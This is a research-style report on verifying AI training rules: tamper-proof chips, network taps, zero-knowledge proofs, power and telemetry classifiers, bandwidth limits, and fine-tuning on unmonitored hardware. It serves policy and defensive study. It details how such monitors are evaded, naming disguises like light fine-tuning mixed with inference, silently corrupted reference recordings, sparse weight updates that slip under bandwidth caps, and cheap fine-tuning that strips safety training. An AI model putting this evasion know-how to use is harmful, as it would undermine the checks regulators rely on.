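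*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the enclosure can be simpler when the verifier wants to check only past work, because it only has to show an inspector that someone opened it. A guarantee about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules. Guarantee processors on different chips could also exchange messages securely and jointly count the operations in a run spread across thousands of chips.

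If enough of the parties approved, they could update the rules. This might let a regulator respond to creative compliance faster than a legislature could. Someone would still have to notice the new practice and write the rule against it as a calculation on data passing through the device.

Both sides have to trust the processor's design, the factory that made it and the enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source so that each side can look for hidden functions. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect separate devices to be easier to secure than features built into AI chips, whose designers put speed first. They also warn that specialised security hardware has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified to a high security level.

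Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment of flexHEG by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are now building. Their estimates make that unlikely for a version built into the chip. They estimate that adding it to the leading designs would take one to four years, and replacing the older chips used in frontier development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A version that engineers attach to existing chips would arrive sooner but would be easier to detach. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years. About a year and a half later, Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development.

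### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world, so that the verifier needs no access to the AI chips. Cankaya's working draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, follows the evidence from the cable to the verdict:

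1. The tap calculates hashes of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A simple glass splitter gives the developer the same stream of light, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
2. The developer keeps the original data, or a way of reproducing it, and a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching data into a sealed facility on its own site.
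4. Each side has its own computer there. Both computers re-run the declared work, compare the output with the recorded traffic and check it against the rules.
5. A result leaves the facility only if the two computers agree.

If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, or the two computers' results differ, the parties investigate.

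The design's main advantage is that neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. They share only optical parts, which are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. But the design depends heavily on guards, cameras and sensors to make sure that no cable or radio signal bypasses the taps. A tap at the boundary also does not stop hidden training inside the building. It does make the results hard to get out without leaving a record, and a developer gains little from a model whose weights it can never move or use.

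Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The full system exists only as a design, and they invite readers of their draft to find faults in it. Making re-runs repeatable is also a problem, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

Cankaya also expects total training FLOP, the figure current laws rely on, to reveal little about compliance with the kinds of rules rival states might want, such as a ban on using approved models for fraud or covert influence campaigns. The taps would record enough to identify each computation, which is far more than a verifier needs to check a compute threshold. To enforce a ban on fraud, the verifier would still need a definition of fraud that software could apply.

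### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer could in principle prove that it ran a certain training program and used a certain amount of computation, while keeping its weights and data private. The verifier would not have to repeat the training or trust the computer that produced the proof.

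The difficulty has been cost. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a different design could reduce the extra cost to the developer to between 2% and 10%. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, starting weights and model design. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor then picks steps and individual numbers at random, and the developer re-runs those steps and proves that the numbers follow from what it hashed.

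Most of the saving comes from checking a sample of the arithmetic instead of all of it. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss them all with probability at most 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. The same formula applies to the 300 records, but this test uses more checks because each one takes little compute.

The design also keeps a running total of operations. The developer declares a maximum at the start, each step's proof adds that step's operations to the total, and no valid proof exists for a step that would take the total over the maximum. For a declared run, this would replace the developer's own estimate with a proved figure. The design still needs network taps, because without independent evidence a developer could commit to a consistent record of training that never took place.

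Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from June 2026, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to correct the weights, at a useful scale. The design covers only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre. It leaves out reinforcement learning and the many recent models that use a fraction of their parameters for each token, so even if it worked fully, it would not at first cover much of how developers now build their strongest models.

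In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only how well the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve on them. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor reveals the test, the developer cannot train for it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model or how much computation the training used. That may not matter much for a law concerned with dangerous capabilities, provided the auditor has a good test.

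### Chips that are not on the list

These guarantees cover only hardware that the verifier knows about. Suppose a developer owns 12,000 chips and has registered 10,000. Even if the verifier checked every record from the registered chips, it would not detect anything done on the other 2,000. At the speed assumed for the example model, those 2,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations, enough to reach the EU's threshold, in about 145 days. They could also fine-tune a model that the registered chips had produced.

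Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards. Fewer than two dozen factories could make these chips in 2023, so counting new chips is feasible. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands by then, and governments may be unable to find many of them. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

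Registered chips can also do undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre documents what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and both sides work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At the speed of the example model, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million, so the verifier has to confirm at least 92% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run, or more than 99% if the data centre has 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues expect external sensors and taps to leave significant margins of error, which would make them least useful at the largest sites.

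### Declared work, undeclared work and the purpose of the rule

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the computation a developer declared happened as described, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires. It also has to check for undeclared work, by confirming that known data centres did nothing else and that no large hidden clusters exist.

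A scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater can choose the method least likely to be caught. If a verifier would catch a false training record 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, a sensible cheater would build the cluster, and the scheme's detection rate would be about 30%. Snapshots, re-runs and zero-knowledge proofs mainly check declared work, so improving them does little good while verifiers remain much worse at finding hidden chips.

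To guard against such failures, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could be sufficient on its own if fully developed. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes could start soon. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and any of them might have noticed a serious violation. That protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work. Employees can also report things no sensor measures, such as why a training run stopped just short of a limit.

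Even a complete set of layers would verify only compliance with technical rules. Baker and colleagues state that it takes "a separate analysis" to show whether those rules address the policy concern behind them. Developer B from the earlier example, whose efficient method kept a highly capable model below the threshold, would pass every check described here.

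## Telling training apart from other work

Some proposals would restrict training but not inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training while preserving access to current AI applications. Under such a rule, a data centre could run existing models for customers but could not train a large one. The same chips can do both, so a verifier has to tell the two apart, preferably without seeing the developer's data or weights.

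### What training looks like from outside

Inference uses only forward passes, in which the model makes predictions. Each training step also includes a backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimiser update then changes the weights.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat the backward pass as a physical constraint on hiding training. Because of this pass, training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A developer can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

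An outsider doesn't usually know how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip running inference uses about as much energy as one training on a third as many tokens. Other static measures have a similar weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved from memory. In 35.3% of them, this ratio fell within the range for training. One of the closest matches was processing a customer's prompt, which loads the chip much as a training forward pass does.

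Researchers therefore study how a chip's readings change over time. During the optimiser update, the chip briefly draws less current because its speed is limited mainly by memory. In a cluster, the chips also exchange their corrections after each backward pass, and their power draw falls by about 30% while they do so. This cycle repeats about once a second. Text generation for customers has no regular rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times.

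The size of a job is another clue, since large-scale training uses thousands of chips for many days. This clue may help a cloud company that rents chips to many customers. Scher and Thiergart think it is unlikely to work between states, because a government that directs all its country's chips can divide a large job into small ones.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. To build theirs, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They collected nine telemetry readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Using 30 seconds of readings, the classifier distinguished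 training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. To estimate how well it would detect new disguises, they left each family out of the training examples in turn and tested the classifier on that family. Accuracy averaged 92.2% and exceeded 90% for 15 of the 20 families.

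An operator could falsify chip telemetry, because the operator's own software reports it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They sampled the current about ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on language models it had not seen. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways.

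The table gives detection rates for disguises that were missing from the classifier's examples.

| Study | Kind of training | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Spread over several chips, four families | 99.6–100% |
| | On one chip, fourteen families | 94% on average, 59% for the hardest |
| | Full fine-tuning, by an operator who had studied the classifier | 87% |
| | Light fine-tuning mixed with inference, by the same operator | 43% |
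| Gargiulo and Kulp | Three of the four disguises | At least 99% |
| | Light fine-tuning mixed with inference | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

Light fine-tuning mixed with permitted work was the hardest class to identify in both studies. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters, so each optimiser update is short and leaves little trace. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip in current during the update. They set its sensitivity to produce no false alarms on their original recordings, so its false-alarm rate on other work could be higher.

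Disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. A developer would be unlikely to accept that delay in a pre-training run that already takes months, but might accept it for a small amount of fine-tuning. The classifiers are therefore weakest at detecting small fine-tuning runs.

Neither study tested anything close to a full training cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a whole data centre with a single power meter outside the operator's control. When the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight types of disguise defeated it with any frequency. Even then, the method detected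 at least 87% of runs from a day of readings, and in small-scale tests the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well. These results are encouraging for the verifier, but they rest on simulated power readings, and the simulated inference in particular has not been compared with real measurements.

### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier can also mislabel permitted work that was missing from its examples. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to new ones. The version whose examples included disguised training labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. The version without those examples made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it missed one kind of hidden training completely.

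Kimpson instead built a program that modeled only the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. The declared work was a small language model processing prompts and generating text on one H200, plus periods when the chip was idle. Kimpson used no examples of training to build the program, then tested it on a day of recordings with 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among declared inference. It detected all 188, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

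The chip was busy for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, so the false-alarm figure is less impressive than it looks. The experiment also left out light fine-tuning mixed with inference, the class that had caused the most trouble in the two earlier studies. A real operator would also have far more than three kinds of work to declare.

The method depends on recordings of declared work. The program learns what that work looks like from one set, and a second set determines how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. When idle time was missing only from the first set, the program treated very unusual readings as normal. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so to a verifier it would have seemed to work perfectly.

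Corrupted recordings caused the same silent failure. If the chip did some training while the reference was being recorded, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. They should also test the monitor on work they know to be training. The monitor that missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, so a single test would have revealed the problem. But a monitor with a corrupted reference could still flag openly run training while missing a hidden run, so the test has to resemble the kind of training the verifier is worried about.

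### How many alarms would be right

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when training is rare. On new recordings, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a verifier examines 10,000 workloads, of which 1% are training:

- The classifier flags about 99 of the 100 training workloads.
- It also flags about 303 of the 9,900 others.
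- The share of correct alarms is 99 ÷ (99 + 303), or about 25%.

If 1% of workloads are training, only about one alarm in four is correct. In the experiment, 97% of alarms were correct because more than half of the recordings were of training. For nine alarms in ten to be correct at that 1% share, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.11%.

A verifier can make its detections more reliable by waiting for repeated alarms, since a large training run lasts much longer than 30 seconds. If false alarms were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would make about 91% of detections correct. But they probably aren't, because a customer's job that resembles training in one 30-second period is likely to resemble it in the next.

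The simulated data centre gives a better idea of what long observation could achieve. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of readings into one decision and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If 1% of runs were training, that rate and the detection of 87% of hidden runs would make about nine in ten alarms correct. They warn that false alarms in a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation.

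The verifier can also adjust how readily the classifier raises an alarm. A regulator looking for a secret training run might accept many false alarms to miss very little, while a cloud company would not want to keep accusing honest customers. In either case, someone has to investigate the alarms, for example by asking the developer for records and re-running part of the work.

### Inference as part of training

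All these experiments treat training and inference as separate activities. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in developing language models, inference is part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model generates answers, the training program updates the weights according to the answers' scores, and the updated model generates the next batch.

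Generating the answers is inference, and developers do it with the same software they use to serve customers. It also accounts for much of the work. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% or more than 90% of each step's time. In their own smaller experiment, with shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

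In reinforcement learning, developers often use separate chips for generating answers and updating the model's weights. Suppose a training run uses 800 chips for the first task and 200 for the second. A perfect classifier would correctly label the 800 as "inference", but all 1,000 are being used to train one model. A verifier who counted only the chips labelled "training" would miss four-fifths of them.

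This problem comes from the meaning of the word "training", so better sensors would not solve it. A sensor can identify the kind of arithmetic a chip is doing, but a rule about training covers a process that may involve many chips doing different things. A monitor can also flag work that leaves a model unchanged. Kimpson included a run that carried out every step of training but discarded each update, and the monitor flagged all of it.

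An online essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, argues that a scheme that restricts communication between servers but permits inference might do little to slow reinforcement learning. The essay also notes that the main difficulty for a developer who tried to exploit this would be sending the chips that generate answers the updated weights they need.

Those transfers are large. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run spread across distant sites in which sending the 32-billion-parameter, 62-gigabyte model to the inference chips took 14 minutes per round on average. A company serving customers can load a model once and use it unchanged for weeks, so frequent new weights are a sign that the inference belongs to a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps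 might be able to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds a particular set of weights at a given time. A cluster that had replaced its declared model with an updated one would fail that test.

### Limiting the bandwidth between servers

A verifier could limit how fast servers can exchange data, making training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. In ordinary large-scale training, servers must constantly combine their corrections to the weights, whereas in inference each server or small group can answer requests without exchanging data with the others.

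Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the average for inference, which was about 10 kilobytes per second. Their estimate for a model with 671 billion parameters gives a similar ratio. They found that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, while text, image and video generation stayed below it.

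Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a working scheme would need an exception for it. Because reinforcement learning depends on repeatedly loading new weights, the exception would have to cover only models the verifier had approved.

The main threat to bandwidth limits is research into training methods that need less communication. Many developers want these methods for ordinary reasons, such as combining chips in different cities. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one published method, which cut the traffic between their servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit remained effective. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would still take about 28 hours.

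Reinforcement learning may be harder to stop in this way. Miahi and Belilovsky found that in a single update, about 99% of a model's weights change so little that the difference disappears when they are rounded to the 16-bit numbers used for inference. Sending only the weights that changed after rounding reduced traffic more than a hundredfold, with no loss of accuracy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction.

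If a verifier limits traffic to 1 megabyte per second, a full copy of the 62-gigabyte model takes about 17 hours to send, but an update a hundred times smaller takes about ten minutes. To make the smaller update take 17 hours, the verifier would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobytes per second. Text generation averaged about that much traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. A limit that low would interfere with the inference the rule is supposed to allow.

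Bandwidth limits therefore look much more effective against pre-training than against reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the essay on slowing AI training recommends also checking what a server's memory contains and whether its outputs match the declared model. Its author at first doubted that governments could introduce such checks at short notice, but later added that both checks were probably workable.

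### Whether the training was allowed

Even a classifier that never made a mistake and could recognise inference belonging to a training run would not show whether the developer had broken a rule. The laws now in force allow training of any size but impose duties above a threshold, and stricter proposals would still permit small runs. The classifier would give the same label to a university fine-tuning a small model, a company that has notified the regulator of a large run and a company hiding one.

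To tell them apart, the verifier needs to know how much training took place, but the signals that reveal the kind of work are poor at measuring the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computation an A100 could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. In their experiments, a chip hid work equal to 41% of its declared capacity. Their worst-case limit was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. The limit fell to about 6% only under several further conditions, including that the verifier could re-run the declared work and knew how fast the chip had been running.

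The verifier also needs to know which model the computation went into and what the developer had permission to do. Cankaya considers the split between training and inference as uninformative on these points as total training FLOP. A company could break a rule against unapproved models by running one, without doing any training.

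## Fine-tuning a compliant model on other hardware

Anyone who has a model's file can keep training it on other hardware. A verifier could therefore know exactly what every chip in a monitored data centre did and still know little about the model that people end up using.

Suppose a law says that a developer must train any model above 10^25 FLOP on monitored chips, and must pass a test for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The example model, with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, falls under this law. Events could then go as follows:

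1. The developer trains the model on 10,000 monitored chips. It declares the run, its records pass a random audit, and the finished model passes the test.
2. Someone copies the weights out of the data centre. At two bytes per parameter the file takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.
3. Someone fine-tunes the copy on chips that nobody monitors.
4. People start using the changed model.

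Every record from the monitored chips remains accurate. An auditor who returns a year later can re-run any part of the original training and get the declared result. The weights in use no longer match the certified weights, but an auditor can discover this only by comparing the two. Comparing their hashes would show that the files differ, but not whether the change was trivial or dangerous.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to Ansari. For the example model, even 0.1% is 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train on 15 billion tokens. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100, this would take 25,000 chip-hours, or about 8 days on 128 chips and 65 days on 16. Renting the chips would cost about $45,000, compared with $45 million for the original training.

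### Who changed the model

Whether anyone has done wrong depends on who copied the weights, who fine-tuned them and why, but the records from the monitored chips are the same in every case.

A developer that fine-tunes its own model on unmonitored chips breaks the law if the law covers all training of the model. If the law covers only training before the test, the developer has followed the text, and the question is whether its conduct would have made sense without the law. Its own 10,000 chips could do this fine-tuning in two and a half hours. Sending the weights to 128 rented chips for eight days instead looks like creative compliance, unless the developer had a good reason, such as a client whose data could not leave the client's premises.

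A developer may also share the weights with a partner firm. A hospital software company that adapts the model to read medical records is doing ordinary business. But if the developer chose the partner to add abilities that the test would have flagged, both firms are practicing creative compliance, much like developer C, which passed a half-trained model to a second firm. If the partner adds such abilities without the developer's knowledge, it has probably broken its contract, and the developer's only fault is having trusted it.

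Customers of closed models rarely get the weights. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), they fine-tune the model on the provider's infrastructure. A verifier could monitor those chips like any others. The customer usually wants a model that is better at some task, but may damage it by accident. Han (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, warns that task-specific fine-tuning can silently erode a model's original safety training. Such accidental damage is neither a breach nor creative compliance, because nobody is trying to escape a rule.

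The hardest case for a regulator is a stranger who downloads open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to use. The hypothetical law binds developers, so it does not apply to the stranger. European law is similar for small changes. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, meaning that it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer has not broken the law either, since it published a model that had passed its test. Yet if the stranger makes the model dangerous, the public is no safer than if the developer had cheated.

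### What a small run can change

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and usually comes near the end of training, is especially easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models' answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities poses little threat. For all 21 models, including five with extra defences against tampering, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74.

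OpenAI did something similar to its own open model, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer difficult science questions about as well as before. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people outside the laboratory have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can therefore only make the work harder.

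A small run can also teach a narrow skill. *m1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers trained an existing model to imitate worked answers, which took a few hours on 16 H100s.

The most striking result on reasoning is in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned an existing model, also with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $12 at the rental price used above. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it generate more reasoning before answering. Current models score far higher, but this result matters here because the improvement is so cheap.

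Two details make the *s1* result less alarming. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model went from 8 correct answers to 15 and then 17. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, Google's Gemini, so the method was a form of distillation that depended on someone else's much larger training run. The choice of examples also mattered, since 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results, while training on the full pool of 59,000 gave little further benefit. An outsider who judged the run by its computation would have missed the source and selection of the examples, which were most of what made it work.

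Researchers had noticed the general pattern before reasoning models existed. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring a post-training improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pre-training compute to raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the study, reports that gains were typically 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-off compute needed for an improvement was below 10% of pre-training compute in every case and often below 0.1%.

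If fine-tuning gave the example model a gain of 5 on a benchmark, the model would score as well on it as one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold, but it might be no better at anything else. Many of the improvements in the survey came from better prompts or software built around the model, without any fine-tuning. The measure is a good way to think about the problem, but the range of 5 to 30 is not a forecast of what 0.1% of fine-tuning will do to a model in 2026.

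### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

A good deal of evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability from creating one. Fine-tuning elicits a capability when it only makes the model more reliable at something it could already produce, and creates one when it enables the model to do something it couldn't do before. Reinforcement learning and imitation of examples can each do either.

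Researchers give the original model many tries at each problem to tell whether training elicited an ability or created it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports this test on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With one random try at each, the original model solved 23.5% of them. With four tries it solved 60%, and with 64 tries it solved all 29. The training had made correct answers more likely, but the original model could already produce them. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached the same conclusion from a broader set of experiments.

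Longer training may do more. When the 2026 experimenters restarted a run that seemed to have stopped improving and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%. They concluded that sustained training can improve reasoning modestly but genuinely. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the question as open.

Improving a model generally seems to take much more compute than improving it at one task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. For the example model, this would be 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 144 times the compute of the small run.

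OpenAI's experiment also found limits to what fine-tuning could achieve. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology, assuming an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and OpenAI's own training methods. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became better at the subject. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers had not expected dramatic gains, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

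Knowledge that a model never had is harder to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer undo most safeguards that developers add after pre-training. The protection disappeared when the models could read the missing information in a prompt or find it with a search tool. Filtering is also not always this effective. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the amount used to train the filtered models, and the small run on the example model would be about twice as large relative to that model's training.

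So the small run probably could not turn a weak model into a dangerous one, but it could remove the safety training from an already capable model and make an unreliable ability reliable. The added reliability matters more when users cannot easily recognise a right answer. A mathematician can ask the original model 64 times and keep the proof that works, but someone following a laboratory procedure cannot easily do that, and gains far more from a model that is right the first time.

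If the dangerous ability is already in the certified model, a tester can find it before release by fine-tuning the model, which is useful to a regulator. Testing the model without fine-tuning may miss it.

### The 16-chip line

A verifier could try to prevent secret fine-tuning by monitoring every cluster large enough to do it. The strictest detailed proposal is the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025.

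The treaty also limits training itself, as set out in *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It. States must report any training run of 10^22 FLOP or more before it starts. The treaty bans any run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training, including fine-tuning, above 10^23 FLOP. Under these rules, the small run on the example model would be legal only if the state reported it beforehand.

The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to reach each limit. The drafters assume the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, about two and a half times the speed used for the example model.

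| Amount of training | FLOP | Time at the example's speed | Time at the drafters' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report begins | 10^22 | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| Example model, fine-tuned at 0.1% | 3.6 × 10^22 | 65 days | 26 days |
| Ban on post-training begins | 10^23 | 6 months | 73 days |
| Ban on all training begins | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |

*Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends the 16-chip line partly by arguing that an unregistered cluster could reach the reporting limit but would need two years to reach 10^24, which is impractically long. This argument is reasonable for training a new model but less convincing for fine-tuning, because the same cluster would reach the threshold at which post-training is banned in 73 days.

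MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that people could also keep using and fine-tuning models from before the treaty, including models trained with far more compute than the new limits allow. MIRI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would let people fine-tune it with up to 2% of that compute, twenty times the share in the example.

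Lowering the line from 16 chips would not help much. The commentary on Article V discusses 8 chips as a possible revision, but halving the number of chips only doubles the time. A single H100 would need nearly three years for the arithmetic of the small run, and two would need less than a year and a half. The line would have to be at about one chip to make the run impractical, and MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. According to the commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, while clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even the 128 chips that would finish the small run in eight days are close to the size at which searching becomes hard.

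Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as methods improve. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. The proposal calls for restricting AI research partly for this reason, and identifies better use of fine-tuning as a development that could endanger the agreement with little warning.

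### Training spread over many small sites

A developer with several clusters below the registration threshold could use them together. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically exchange compressed corrections over the internet and combine them. The treaty's definition of a cluster already includes chips networked to perform workloads together, so using small sites this way without registering them would be a breach. This is hard to enforce because an inspector who finds one small site may not be able to prove that it belongs to anything larger, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges.

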